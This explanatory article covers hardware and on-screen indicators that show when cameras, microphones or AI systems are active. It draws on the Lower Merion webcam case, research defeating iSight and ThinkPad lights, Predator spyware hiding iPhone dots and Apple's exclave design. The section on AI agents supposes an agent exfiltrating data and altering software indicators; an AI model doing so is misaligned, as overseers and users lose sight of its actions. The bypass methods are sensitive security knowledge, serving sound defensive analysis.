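# Tamper-resistant hardware indicators that an AI system is recording or acting

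## What an activity indicator is and what it has to withstand

An activity indicator is a signal, such as the light beside a laptop's camera or a dot on a screen, that tells someone a device is doing a particular thing. *iSeeYou*, Brocker and Checkoway's study of Apple's early webcams, points out that a keyboard takes input only when somebody presses a key, while a passive sensor takes input from people who do nothing and may not know the sensor is on. Cameras and microphones therefore need indicators. Engineers have tried to build ones that stay accurate even when the device's software can't be trusted, and several of those attempts have publicly failed. The same problem now arises with AI systems that watch, listen or act on a person's behalf.

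### The Lower Merion laptops

In September 2008 the Lower Merion School District, in the suburbs of Philadelphia, began giving its high school students MacBooks to take home. The laptops had LANrev, a program for managing thousands of computers from a central server, which included a feature called TheftTrack for recovering stolen machines. Once a technician had switched TheftTrack on for a laptop, the laptop sent its network address to the server at a set interval, normally every fifteen minutes. If the technician had chosen those options, it also sent a picture from the camera and an image of the screen. Over 18 months the district collected more than 30,000 camera pictures this way. The green light beside the camera came on briefly each time, and Brocker and Checkoway note that it worked exactly as it was supposed to.

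The fullest account is Ballard Spahr's *Report of Independent Investigation* (2010), which the school board commissioned from the law firm after a student's family sued. Forensic consultants recovered 30,564 camera pictures and 27,428 screen images from the student laptop program. Staff had turned on TheftTrack 177 times for those laptops, 101 of those times only to get the network address. Eighty-seven percent of the recovered images came from 12 laptops on which staff neglected to turn tracking off after the machines were found. For instance, thieves took six laptops from a locker room in September 2008, and the police recovered all six within a week. The district reissued them to students that autumn, but tracking continued on five until March 2009.

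WHYY's *Despite webcam privacy issues, supervisors never raised red flags* reports that the cameras captured walls and dark rooms, but also classrooms, students' homes, and students and their relatives. Ballard Spahr found no evidence that staff had used the feature to spy on students, and blamed missing policies, poor records and overzealous technicians. Nobody had formally told the families that the feature existed. The district settled this suit and a second student's suit in October 2010 for $610,000.

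Some students and teachers saw the light come on for a moment or heard about it from others, and some teachers covered the lens. One of the two employees who could activate TheftTrack thought covering it was unnecessary. He wrote to his director in 2009 that the camera could not run without "the little green light being on", so people would know. It is less clear what they would have understood from the light. *Statement of Kevin S. Bankston* (Bankston, 2010), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites press reports in which several students said school officials had told them the light was a "glitch". Bankston did not vouch for those reports. One principal told Ballard Spahr that he had answered such questions by saying the district could take pictures remotely but did so only when a laptop was reported stolen, which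 he mistakenly believed.

### The parts of a protected laptop

A later MacBook with Apple's T2 security chip contains most of the relevant mechanisms. Its indicator is again a green light by the camera. Apple's *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air, or MacBook Pro with a cover* states that the camera cannot activate without that light. Engineers try to ensure this with an interlock, which is wiring meant to prevent a sensor from running without its light.

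The microphone instead has a cut-off switch, a control that physically disconnects a sensor or its power. Closing the laptop's lid disconnects the microphone. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* explains that the camera stays connected because the closed lid already blocks its whole view.

The rest is software, and it matters where each piece runs. Firmware is the software that runs on a component's own small processor, such as the one in a webcam. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that almost all electronic devices contain firmware and that a device may never receive an update to it. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls all ordinary programs. An intruder who takes over the kernel can falsify nearly anything those programs display, including an on-screen dot that shows the camera is on.

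For that reason, chip designers keep some work out of the kernel's reach in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. According to TechTarget's *trusted execution environment (TEE)*, its purpose is to store and process data in a protected environment. The T2 chip in this MacBook contains one kind of TEE, a secure enclave, which protects encryption keys and fingerprint data. CyberScoop reported that, according to Apple, laptops with the T2 chip have the microphone cut-off.

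### Five conditions

For an indicator to protect anyone, five things have to be true:

1. The activity leaves a physical trace, such as a current in a wire.
2. The signal follows that trace, and does not depend on a program's account of what the device is doing.
3. Nobody with a motive can break the link between the two.
4. The intended reader notices the signal and understands it.
5. The reader can act on it.

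The Lower Merion light responded to a physical trace of recording, because an interlock between the camera's image sensor and its processor lit it whenever the sensor was sending pictures. The interlock worked in that case because TheftTrack used the camera in the ordinary way. Brocker and Checkoway later showed that software could take pictures with the same model of camera without turning on the light.

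The light plainly failed to make students understand what the camera was doing. It flashed for a moment, normally at fifteen-minute intervals, so a student had to be looking at the right time. Any program that used the camera lit the same light, so a student who saw a flash could not tell TheftTrack from a video chat. Ballard Spahr used this ambiguity to reassure people, saying that only 76 of the activations on student laptops involved images and that an unexplained flash on a laptop outside that group almost certainly had some other cause. That was true, but a student looking at a flashing light in 2009 could not know which group the laptop was in. The district could have explained, but its technology director reportedly declined to tell students about TheftTrack because doing so could "defeat its purpose". If officials did also call the light a glitch, they talked students out of a correct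 reading without anyone touching the hardware.

The last condition, being able to act, was only partly met. Tape over the lens protected the teachers who used it from the camera. Dale (2010), in *Suit*, reported for the Associated Press that students were taping over cameras and microphones within days of the suit's filing. They had few other options, since only two district employees could turn TheftTrack off and, as Bankston complained, manufacturers supplied neither lens caps nor hard-wired power switches for cameras. Tape could not prevent the 27,428 screen images, and the laptop had no light to show when they were being taken.

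### Lit when on, lit when off

An indicator can fail silently, by not showing an activity that is happening, or give a false signal, by showing a state the device is not in. An attacker needs one or the other depending on what the indicator stands for.

A camera light is lit when the sensor is on. People assume the camera is off when the light is dark, so an attacker can record unnoticed by disabling the light. Ordinary wear can also mislead people, since a camera with a dead bulb looks like one that is off. Some smart speakers instead have a light that is lit when the microphone is off. Disabling that light doesn't help an eavesdropper, because an owner who sees it dark will assume the microphone is on. The eavesdropper has to keep the light on while the microphone runs.

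| | Lit when the sensor is on | Lit when the sensor is off |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Camera light | Mute light |
| What reassures the reader | Darkness | Light |
| What defeats it | Cutting the light | Faking the light |
| Result of the attack | Silent failure | False signal: "off" while the sensor runs |
| If the bulb dies | Recording goes unnoticed | The reader suspects recording |

Designers therefore want a camera's sensor to lose power if its light does, but want a mute light to be able to receive current only while the microphone has none. The mute light fails more safely, but people have to know to expect it. A visitor who has never seen the speaker before will not realise that an unlit mute light means the microphone may be on.

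Correct wiring may not be enough to earn people's trust. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu et al., 2026) reviews research showing that people distrust both webcam lights and the mute buttons on smart speakers. The distrust can persist even when the mute button does stop the microphone from capturing sound, because pressing it doesn't show how it works. Many owners instead unplug the speaker, which means waiting for it to restart but stops the microphone in a way anyone can understand.

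### Adversaries and readers

The school district in Lower Merion owned the laptops whose cameras it operated, so it had every right to install software on them. The person who needed the light was only the user. Most discussion of webcam lights is instead about a stranger who breaks in over the internet. At least four kinds of adversary are worth distinguishing, and they can reach different parts of a device.

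| Adversary | What the adversary can usually change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote malware | Programs, and sometimes the kernel or firmware | A stalker or criminal operating a webcam from afar |
| The device's owner | Settings and installed software, and often the device itself | A school or employer; a wearer of smart glasses who wants the recording light dark |
| The maker | The circuit design, the firmware and later updates | A company that profits from collecting data |
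| Someone with physical access | The light, the wiring and the casing | A thief, a repairer or a member of the household |

Bankston's 2010 list included stalkers, criminals, foreign governments, schools, employers and police investigators. Do and colleagues design only against remote attackers and against makers and app developers, whom they call "honest but curious", meaning that these companies stay within the law but have strong reasons to gather data. They assume that no adversary can touch the device, and they consider only devices that people own and operate themselves. These limits are sensible for designing a better webcam cover, but they exclude the Lower Merion students, who did not own their laptops, and guests in a house with someone else's smart speaker.

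That guest is a bystander, a person within range of a device who neither owns nor controls it. The parents and siblings in the Lower Merion pictures were also bystanders, and had even less reason than the students to know what a green flash meant. The user, who operates the device, sees it often enough to learn how it normally behaves. An overseer is a person or body responsible for supervising an AI system, such as an operator, auditor or regulator. The Lower Merion school board was in a comparable position with its technicians. Five of its nine members had children with the laptops, but Ballard Spahr found no evidence that any member understood how many pictures TheftTrack could collect. Overseers are usually too far from the machine to see an indicator light, so they need evidence that can be sent to them, such as remote attestation, a report of what software a machine has loaded, signed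 with a key held in hardware.

Calling an indicator "unspoofable" is meaningful only if the claim specifies the adversary and the person reading the indicator. Apple says, for example, that software with kernel privileges cannot interfere with its microphone disconnect, and neither can the software on the T2 chip or other firmware. That covers malware at any level and, on the face of it, even an update from Apple. The camera light on the newer MacBook Neo is part of the screen, and Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* claims only that no "untrusted software", even with kernel privileges, can use the camera without visibly turning on the light. The design relies partly on system software, so it gives less protection than the microphone disconnect to a user who counts Apple among the adversaries. Both statements describe what Apple set out to build, and neither addresses a person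 who opens the case or puts a sticker over the light.

Makers can aim to guard against that person with tamper-resistant construction, which is hard to alter, or tamper-evident construction, which shows afterwards that someone altered it. A seal on a casing might satisfy an auditor who inspects it every month, but it doesn't help a bystander who relies on the indicator before the next inspection.

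### What changes with AI

Camera lights suit sensing that starts and stops. If an assistant watches or listens continuously, its light would correctly stay on all day, but people nearby would learn nothing from it after the first hour. They would want to know when the assistant stores something, analyses it or sends it elsewhere, none of which has to be detectable at the sensor. Relatedly, Do and colleagues limit their designs to the moment of collection because transfer, storage and processing typically happen in systems that users cannot reach.

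An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as clicking, running programs or sending messages with little human direction. It may not use a camera or microphone at all. Its work on a person's computer is more like TheftTrack's screen capture, in which software took images of the screen and sent them out with no light to signal it. The agent's work leaves physical traces, because the processor draws power and the network carries traffic, but ordinary programs leave the same traces. Traffic alone may not reveal whether an agent is fetching a web page for its user or exfiltrating data, which means sending it out of a system without authorization. The agent also runs on the machine that would have to display the warning. If it has enough privileges there, the agent, or anyone who has taken control of it, can also alter an indicator that depends on software.

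## Lights wired to the camera

The camera in the Lower Merion MacBooks was Apple's first built-in iSight, which has two main chips. An image sensor captures the picture, and a small controller passes it to the computer. A wire called the standby line runs from the controller to the sensor. One state of the line puts the sensor to sleep, so it sends no pictures and draws little power, and the other wakes it to start sending.

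Apple attached the camera's light to this same wire. The sleep state turns the light off and the wake state turns it on. The controller has no separate output for the light, so no firmware can use the wire to wake the sensor without also turning on the light.

### How the interlock failed

Brocker and Checkoway found two design faults that together defeated this arrangement. One was a setting that made the sensor ignore the standby line. With the setting on, the sensor kept sending pictures while the line was in its sleep state, and the light, which still followed the line, stayed off. The sensor's data sheet described the setting.

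The other fault let ordinary software change that setting. Only the camera's firmware could configure the sensor, but the camera had no permanent storage for its firmware, so the computer sent it a copy whenever it powered up. Any program could later replace that copy, even without administrator privileges, and the controller didn't check where the replacement came from. Brocker and Checkoway wrote a demonstration program that recorded video with the light off. If Apple had fixed either fault, the demonstration would have failed, because trustworthy firmware would never have used the setting, and without the setting even malicious firmware would have turned on the light.

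Their result covers only the first generation of built-in iSight cameras, which Apple put in the iMac G5 and in early Intel-based iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros until roughly 2008. They made no claim about later models. They also assumed the attacker could already run a program on the victim's computer, outside Apple's restrictions on App Store software. Most malware that spies through webcams meets that condition.

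Brocker and Checkoway reported the fault to Apple in July 2013 and included their code. Apple's employees followed up several times but never told them of any plan to fix it. The pair presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2014.

Existing machines were hard to repair. New firmware could not protect the camera, because the controller chip handled requests to replace the firmware by itself and no firmware running on it could refuse them. Brocker and Checkoway instead released iSightDefender, an addition to the Mac's kernel that blocked such requests before they reached the camera. It stopped ordinary programs, but they acknowledged that malware with full administrative control could still alter the kernel and get around it.

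Brocker and Checkoway quote a 2013 thread on a hacking forum in which people who spied through webcams agreed that nobody could disable the light because it was "built into the hardware". Some suggested persuading the victim that the light was normal instead.

The iSight's light was part of the hardware, as the forum members said, but it was wired to the sensor's standby input rather than directly to the image output. Software could change the setting that determined whether that input had any effect. Judging a claim that a light is "hardwired" therefore requires knowing exactly what the light is wired to and whether any configurable part lies between that point and the image.

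### Three safer circuits

Brocker and Checkoway sketched three places where a designer could attach the light instead.

One option is to link the lamp to the sensor's power. Many image sensors have a separate power connection for the part that responds to light. A single output from the controller can switch on both this supply and the lamp, so the sensor can't take pictures without the lamp coming on. An attacker can't get around this by changing the sensor's settings, because an unpowered sensor captures nothing. However, the maker can't keep that part of the sensor powered and ready without also lighting the lamp.

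The light could also be wired to the sensor's reset line. The controller would hold the sensor in reset whenever the camera was idle, and releasing it would turn on the light. Reset restores the sensor's factory state, so the controller would have to send a few dozen bytes of settings before every use, which would slightly delay the first picture.

The designer can also use the signals a sensor produces as it sends an image, such as the pulses that mark the start of each line or frame. A small circuit lights the lamp if one of these signals has changed in the past few milliseconds. This ties the lamp most closely to the pictures, but it is easy to get wrong. If the circuit's timing doesn't match the sensor's, the lamp will not stay lit during recording. More seriously, the sensor's settings can often change what the signals mean, the same kind of weakness that defeated the iSight's lamp.

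Some cameras combine the sensor and controller in one chip, which leaves fewer places to attach a lamp. A dedicated output pin for the lamp would be enough, but chip designers usually prefer to give each pin several uses. Brocker and Checkoway expected even these chips to have a separate power connection for the sensor, so a designer could still use the power-based circuit.

As described, none of these circuits would stop the camera if the lamp burned out, because each turns on the lamp alongside the sensor, and the sensor doesn't need the lamp to work.

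A trustworthy light also leaves the firmware exposed to other kinds of misuse. Brocker and Checkoway reprogrammed an iSight to present itself to the computer as a keyboard and type commands. They did this from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to confine whatever runs in it, and the commands took effect on the real computer outside. Their advice on firmware applies to any device attached to a computer:

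1. Store the firmware permanently on the camera, so that the computer doesn't have to supply it at every start.
2. Use a controller that can refuse unwanted replacements.
3. Accept an update only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature from the maker.
4. Let only administrators send updates, as an extra layer in case the other measures fail.

The iSight's controller could not meet the second requirement. Brocker and Checkoway called this widely used chip "inappropriate for use in any system where security is a consideration".

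### The ThinkPad X230

A decade later, Konovalov (2024) showed in *Lights Out*, a talk at a security conference in Seoul, that software could turn off the camera light on Lenovo's ThinkPad X230 while the camera kept recording. The X230's design was weaker than the iSight's. Konovalov discovered that the camera's firmware could be replaced when he accidentally ruined the cameras in two of his own laptops.

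The X230 has no interlock. Its light is connected to a general-purpose output on the camera's controller chip, not to the sensor, so it comes on only when the firmware turns it on. Lenovo had followed the first of Brocker and Checkoway's recommendations by storing the firmware in permanent memory on the camera. But the camera accepted replacement firmware from the computer without validating it, so anyone who could replace the firmware could control the light.

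According to Konovalov, the X220 uses the same camera, and other laptops of that period probably do too. He described three situations in which software can control a webcam's light:

- **The camera offers the control as a built-in function.** He suspected this of the ThinkPad X13, but called it a guess. Brocker and Checkoway had criticised a Logitech webcam that let its owner switch off the light, because malware can use any control that the owner can.
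- **An attacker can replace the firmware that runs the light.** This was the case with the X230. Proper signature checks prevent it.
- **The genuine firmware has a bug that lets an attacker take it over.** Signature checks don't help, because the firmware is the maker's own and passes them.

The last of these is why he advised manufacturers to make the light come on whenever the sensor has power, and why he called signature checking "great but bypassable". He also concluded that software can control the lights on many webcams. His evidence for that is weaker than for the X230, consisting of one camera he had examined closely, the older iSight result and his guess about the X13. But his argument doesn't depend on how common the fault is, because a light controlled by firmware is only as reliable as the firmware.

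Lenovo's security team contacted Konovalov before the talk and asked for details. The team told him that older systems such as the X230, which Lenovo no longer supported, did not validate firmware updates. It also said that since 2019, Lenovo's image processors had checked a digital signature on camera firmware.

Not every camera Lenovo sold had those checks. *An APT… through your webcam* (Kaminsky, 2025), written for the security company Kaspersky, describes BadCam, an attack that researchers at the firm Eclypsium presented in August 2025. Two Lenovo plug-in webcams, the 510 FHD and the Performance FHD, accepted new firmware from a program with ordinary user privileges, without any cryptographic check. The researchers made the cameras pose as keyboards and did not target the light. Brocker and Checkoway had made the iSight pose as a keyboard in much the same way twelve years earlier. Reinstalling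 the operating system would not have removed the malicious firmware, because it was stored in the camera. Lenovo has since released patches for both models, and Kaminsky knew of no real-world attack that used the fault.

### Apple's later lights

Apple changed its camera after the first iSight, but most of what is publicly known about the newer circuits comes from two anonymous former employees. Gruber (2019), who writes a blog about Apple, published an account from an engineer who had worked closely with the drivers for Mac webcams. The engineer wrote that in every camera after the first, a signal from the sensor lit the lamp, and that firmware had no control over it. He believed the signal was vertical sync, which marks the start of each frame. The camera also verified any new firmware before accepting it.

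Gruber offered to "wager real money" that software could not circumvent the light on any Mac released in the 2010s. But the design he described is close to Brocker and Checkoway's third circuit, and could have the same weakness if the sensor's settings can alter the signal.

In November 2024, Konovalov's work prompted a discussion of Mac camera lights on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One commenter, axoltl, claimed to have been on Apple's security team when Brocker and Checkoway gave their talk, and to have tried to reproduce their result on newer MacBooks. The commenter would not reveal the outcome, but wrote that Apple then decided to redesign how the light turns on, with axoltl as the security architect. axoltl later added that relying on the sensor to signal that it is active may be "technically hard-wired" but "is not foolproof".

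The redesign, as axoltl described it, uses a custom power chip on the small circuit board that holds the camera. The chip has three protections:

- It supplies voltage for the light whenever the sensor has any power at all.
- It sets a minimum brightness. Individual lamps vary, so Apple adjusts each one to look the same, and without a fixed lower limit software might use that adjustment to make the light too dim to see.
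- It keeps the light on for a minimum time, which axoltl recalled as three seconds.

No firmware takes part in any of this, according to axoltl, on MacBooks made after 2014.

This account fits the advice from Brocker and Checkoway and, later, Konovalov. Its technical detail makes it credible, but it is still an anonymous recollection. Apple has stated publicly that the camera can't turn on without its light, without explaining what prevents it. Another commenter in the thread complained that many people repeated that Apple had fixed the light, though nobody outside the company had examined the hardware to confirm it. The commenter axoltl replied that an outside check would be welcome and that readers had "absolutely no reason to trust me".

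Laptop owners are in a worse position than these commenters, since few could judge a circuit diagram even if Apple published one. Do and colleagues recommend linking a sensor's power supply to its indicator so that users can verify what the sensor is doing. Users can see whether the indicator is lit, but its accuracy depends on hidden wiring. According to Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026), recent MacBook Airs and MacBook Pros still have a dedicated light, while iPhones and the MacBook Neo draw a green dot on the screen.

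### Single pictures and the minimum lit time

A light that is on only while the camera's sensor is on may go out before anyone sees it, because a program needs the sensor for only a moment to take a still picture. The engineer who wrote to Gruber thought malware could not keep the light off, and his remaining concern was that the light might be on too briefly to be noticed.

Gruber also quotes Joanna Stern, a technology columnist at The Wall Street Journal, who asked a security expert to break into her computers as a test. He got into her 2015 MacBook Air only after she had installed extra software, turned off protections and approved a request for camera access. Because he was taking still pictures, the light "only lit up for a second", less than the three seconds axoltl remembered. Stern may not have meant "a second" literally, or the laptop may have been too early to include a redesign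 that Apple began only after a talk in August 2014.

Keeping the light on after the camera stops requires a timer, which confused some commenters in the Hacker News thread. varenc, who had a script that regularly photographed him, noticed that his Mac's light stayed on even when the camera captured a single frame. He thought firmware must be causing the delay, and aftbit concluded that, if so, the light was not hardwired. According to axoltl, a counter in the power chip does the timing. Software can't shorten the delay by cutting power to the chip, because the same supply feeds the main processor and the whole computer would shut down.

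Other commenters asked why Apple hadn't simply used a capacitor, which stores a little charge and could keep the light on after the sensor stopped. The commenter axoltl gave several reasons. Capacitors can vary by 20 percent from their stated value and lights vary too, so the light might stay on for three seconds on one laptop and five on another. It would also fade out, when Apple wanted it to switch off sharply. And because the capacitor would need time to charge, the light would come on slightly after the sensor did.

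Keeping the light on for three seconds is a compromise. If a program took one picture every fifteen minutes, as TheftTrack normally did, somebody who glanced at the laptop at a random moment would have a one in 300 chance of seeing the light. People working at the screen have a better chance, because a light that comes on near their line of sight can catch their attention. The delay does nothing when the room is empty, and one commenter objected that he worried more about pictures taken while he was away from the screen.

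Another commenter pointed out that with a much longer delay, such as a day after each picture, the light would be on so often that owners would stop paying attention to it. The person who had raised the objection suggested adding a second lamp that stays on longer and perhaps dims with time, so that one lamp shows current use and the other shows recent use. This would help an owner who comes back to the laptop while the second lamp is still lit. In axoltl's view, the light was only ever a last resort, for when an attacker had already got past the permission system and the protections around the kernel.

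### Second cameras and cameras that never switch off

Even a reliable interlock covers only the sensor it is attached to. Many Windows laptops have an infrared camera beside the ordinary one, used to recognise the owner's face at login. In early 2026 Matt Organ reported finding that what he had taken for a light sensor on his Lenovo Yoga 9 2-in-1 was such a camera. He said it could record video without turning on the camera light, and that the laptop's privacy flap did not cover it. This is a single report, from a laptop running Linux, and people who replied suggested that Windows might restrict access to the infrared camera more tightly.

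Microsoft's *Camera privacy shutters and kill switches* sets out what the company's hardware tests require of Windows laptops. A visible light must be on whenever the camera's image processor is capturing data from a sensor, and this applies to infrared cameras too. An infrared camera needs a lamp to illuminate the face, and if that lamp gives off visible light, Microsoft accepts it as the indicator and only recommends turning on the regular camera light as well. An owner could easily fail to recognise the infrared lamp as an indicator.

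The requirement specifies when the light must be on, but not what should turn it on. Microsoft had considered going further. Kelly, a developer working on a camera processor, quoted the company's 2021 guidance in a question on its support site. The guidance described a hardware-controlled version in which a signal such as the sensor's power or data clock would turn on the light without any firmware. The data clock is less safe than the power signal because it is a sensor output, which the sensor's settings may be able to change.

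Microsoft also makes an exception for what it calls "always-on AI experiences", such as a laptop that uses its camera to detect whether someone is sitting in front of it. Different rules for the light apply while a dedicated presence-detection chip has exclusive use of the camera. If the light came on whenever the sensor had power, it would be on all day. To keep it off during presence detection, a manufacturer needs a component that controls which uses of the sensor turn on the light, and anyone who can reprogram that component can change which uses do.

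## Indicators drawn on the screen

Phones generally have no separate camera lamp, so their makers put the indicator on the display. Apple did this on the iPhone with iOS 14 in September 2020. A green dot at the top of the screen means an app is using the camera, and possibly the microphone too. An orange dot means it is using only the microphone. Legitimate apps can't turn the dots off, but ordinary system software, which the kernel controls, produced them.

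### How iOS 14 produced the dots

*How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators* (Avraham and Ke, 2026) traces the iPhone's recording dots to SpringBoard, the program that runs the home screen. Whenever the camera or microphone started or stopped, SpringBoard received an update from elsewhere in iOS and changed the dots to match. The dots therefore depended on these updates and were not tied to the sensor's power or output.

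The kernel decides which memory each program may read and change. An intruder who controls it can alter SpringBoard's memory and discard the message before SpringBoard acts on it. The sensor then runs with no indicator on the screen.

Steffin and Classen (2025), in *Modern iOS Security Features*, describe hiding the dot by interfering at a different point. On an iPhone 8 running iOS 16, which they had jailbroken to remove Apple's restrictions on what software could do, they modified the system service that handled audio and video for apps. Changing the parts most obviously connected with the indicator had no effect, but blanking out the service's information about which app was using the sensor made the dot disappear. They assumed that this service was responsible for the dot, whereas Avraham and Ke name SpringBoard. Both could be right, if the service supplied the information and SpringBoard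 displayed it.

Steffin and Classen also warned that ordinary apps could send requests to this service, so an attacker might take it over without controlling the kernel. Apple reduced that risk in iOS 17 by splitting the service into several services with fewer privileges.

### Predator

Avraham and Ke work for Jamf, a company that sells security software for Apple devices. In February 2026 they published an analysis of Predator, commercial spyware developed by Intellexa and Cytrox. Smalley links Predator to the surveillance of politicians and activists around the world in *Research*, a news report on their findings. The US Commerce Department put Intellexa on a trade blacklist in July 2023. Use of the spyware seems to have slowed, but researchers still found signs of it in several countries in late 2025.

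Predator hides the dots and leaves the rest of the phone working, so the owner has little reason to suspect anything. In January 2022 the security company ZecOps, now part of Jamf, demonstrated an earlier, cruder approach, in which malware fakes a shutdown and keeps the camera and microphone running behind a dark screen.

SpringBoard collects camera and microphone updates together before it changes the display. Predator intercepts them there, so one interception keeps both the green and orange dots from appearing. Avraham and Ke also found abandoned code in Predator that interfered with drawing the dots instead. That approach would have needed two interceptions and might have conflicted with the display system.

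Predator's component for recording internet calls doesn't hide the orange dot itself, so operators have to turn on the hiding separately before they start recording.

Predator can hide the dots only on a phone that its operators have already fully compromised, including the kernel, by some other means, so Avraham and Ke did not report a new flaw in iOS. This requirement limits what an ordinary criminal could learn from the technique, but it does little to protect the people Predator targets. Apple meant the dots partly as a defence against spyware, and spyware of this quality controls the kernel before it turns on the microphone.

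### A missing dot without a compromised kernel

Attackers did not always need control of the kernel. *Who needs permissions and the orange dot that never lit* (Tsytsarkin, 2026) describes a flaw that let an ordinary app record from the microphone after the user had refused it permission. Tsytsarkin works in Red Team X, a group at Meta that looks for security flaws.

The fault lay in how Apple's audio service identified the program asking to record. It accepted whatever identity the app supplied, so the app could pose as the audio service itself, whose recordings needed no permission. The system then attributed the recording to the audio service. On the version Tsytsarkin analysed, the orange dot stayed off and the logs did not show the app using the microphone. A later test version appeared to restore the dot, although the app could still record.

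Apple fixed the flaw in August 2026. In its patch notes, it warned that an app might "leak sensitive user information" but did not mention the microphone or the dot. Tsytsarkin had found a silent failure caused by a mistaken record of who was recording. This kind of error could not affect a lamp on the sensor's power supply.

Google added similar indicators in Android 12, released in 2021. A green icon appears in the corner of the screen when an app uses the camera or microphone, then shrinks to a green dot. Android uses one colour for both sensors, so someone who sees only the dot has to open a panel to find out which is running. In the standard design, as in Apple's original one, system software draws the indicator from the operating system's records of sensor use, so an intruder who controls the kernel could falsify those records or the picture on the screen.

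### Moving the dot out of the kernel's reach

Apple's replacement uses exclaves, the company's name for software components that run isolated from the kernel on its recent chips. Tsai's *Apple Exclaves* quotes the pseudonymous writer Random Augustine, who explains that an enclave lies inside a territory's boundary, while an exclave lies outside it but keeps its ties to the main territory.

A small program called the Secure Page Table Monitor makes the isolation possible. It has higher privileges than the kernel and alone controls which parts of memory each component may use. The kernel can send requests to an exclave, but the monitor prevents the kernel from reading or rewriting the exclave's memory. The exclaves also have their own small kernel.

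Steffin and Classen worked out much of this by taking Apple's software apart, with almost no official documentation. Apple published its own account in November 2026, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*, summarises. Together the two sources give this sequence:

1. A program asks for the camera or microphone, and the kernel passes the request to the exclaves. Steffin and Classen found this route in the parts of the kernel's code that Apple publishes.
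2. An isolated component starts the sensor and causes the indicator to show. A comment by Apple's programmers in the same code states that starting a sensor also displays any indicators. Steffin and Classen inferred that a component called the Exclave Indicator Controller was in charge.
3. The exclaves send the dot to the display without going through the kernel. This was speculation on Steffin and Classen's part. Apple had removed the relevant code from the published version, and they relied on the names of components that seemed to connect the exclaves with the display's own processor.
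4. The controller confirms that the indicator is on and has been visible for long enough. Only then does it let the full sound or video reach the main operating system. Apple states this directly.

Apple's account also confirms that the Exclave Indicator Controller exists and does roughly the job that Steffin and Classen attributed to it. It also mentions a display exclave on the iPhone, which fits their guess about how the dot is drawn. That exclave checks that the dot's pixels are bright enough and that neighbouring pixels don't obscure them.

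The old dot appeared if SpringBoard received an accurate message. In the new design, one component controls both the indicator and the sensor, so it doesn't need a report from any other component. It can also withhold the recording if the indicator fails, which the wired circuits that Brocker and Checkoway proposed could not do.

The MacBook lamp described by axoltl stays on for a minimum time, but the program gets its picture immediately. An exclave device makes the program wait for even a single frame until the indicator has been visible.

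Outsiders have done little to test these protections. Steffin and Classen hid the dot, but only the old version, on a phone without exclaves. On one of Apple's research phones, they could call some exclave functions but failed to get any sensor data out. They described their work as an architectural overview and left a full security analysis to others.

### Which devices have it

Apple introduced the mechanism without announcing it. 9to5Mac's *The M4 iPad Pro has a new privacy feature* reports that Guilherme Rambo, a developer who studies Apple's system software, discovered it on the iPad Pro released in 2024. Rambo called it Secure Indicator Light. 9to5Mac later found it in the firmware for the iPhone 16. In March 2026 Apple published its claim about the MacBook Neo's camera, and its November account named several more products.

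| Device | What the indicator covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| iPad Pro with M4 chip | Camera and microphone | Rambo's discovery, reported by 9to5Mac |
| iPhone 16 models | Camera and microphone | Firmware examined by 9to5Mac |
| MacBook Neo | Camera; Rambo says the microphone too | Apple's statements |
| iPhone 18 Pro, iPhone 18 Pro Max and iPhone Duo | Camera and microphone | Apple's account, reported by Pogorelec |
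| HomeView, a smart display | Camera, using a separate light | Apple's account, reported by Pogorelec |

The list that Pogorelec reports doesn't include the iPad Pro or the iPhone 16. Apple may have been describing a newer version of the system, or promoting its newest products. There is evidence that both devices have the mechanism, but it would be unsafe to assume that they also have the brightness and visibility checks Apple described in 2026.

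An iPhone owner can't settle the matter by looking, because the dots have the same colours whether SpringBoard or an exclave controls them.

### Sensing without the indicator

In its November account, Apple also changes what a dark indicator means. HomeView can recognise up to six people by face and voice, which requires it to keep watching and listening. Microsoft made an exception to its camera-light rules for laptops that do something similar. Apple instead divides sensor use into two modes.

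In ambient mode the exclaves process the sound or video themselves and then discard it. They pass on only a simple result, such as that a particular sound occurred or that a registered user is present. In active mode the full recording can go to the main operating system, and the secure indicator shows that this is happening. Tsai (2026), in *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing*, quotes Apple's promise of a "tamper-resistant signal whenever their sensors are fully active". This promise doesn't cover ambient mode, in which the sensor is on but not "fully active".

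This solves the problem of a light that stays on all day and everybody learns to ignore. However, a dark indicator now means only that the main operating system isn't receiving the full picture, and the camera may still be on. Visitors to a house with a HomeView are unlikely to know this, and the device presumably has to examine their faces to tell that they aren't registered users.

The arrangement also depends on the exclaves passing only the necessary results to the main operating system, and Apple says it audits each connection to ensure this. Users can't check this from the indicator, because it would stay dark even if a connection let through more than Apple intended.

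### The dispute over the MacBook Neo

Apple's other recent laptops have a dedicated camera lamp, but the MacBook Neo uses an on-screen dot instead. In his first review, Gruber assumed this was a step backwards. He changed his mind within days and explained why on his site, Daring Fireball, relying heavily on a note from Rambo.

Malware with enough privileges could be expected to paint over an on-screen dot. Rambo argued that the exclave is separate from the kernel and draws the dot directly onto the screen hardware, so malware that controls the kernel can't turn on the camera without the dot appearing. He concluded that the dot was "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light", and Gruber called the design very secure. In *Apple’s Camera Indicator Lights* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed Gruber's reasoning and called the system "really well-designed", but added no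 analysis of his own.

An indicator that is safe against the kernel is "almost as secure as a lamp" only if attackers rarely get further than the kernel. Saagar Jha rejected this assumption in a reply that appears in *The Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera Indicator* (Tsai, 2026). "Sophisticated exploits achieve privileges beyond the kernel's all the time," he wrote. Researchers have broken into other trusted execution environments, which makes his point plausible in general, though he gave no example involving exclaves. He accepted that the dot was hard to bypass and a good choice where a hardwired light wasn't available, but considered it "substantially less secure" than a light that software can't reach, because the dot was still software.

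Jha and Rambo both rank a wired lamp above an indicator drawn on the screen, but they disagree about how much better it is. Jha claims that a hardwired light can't be compromised the way software can. That is true of a lamp that shares the sensor's power supply, but not of every wired lamp, since Brocker and Checkoway defeated the iSight's with software.

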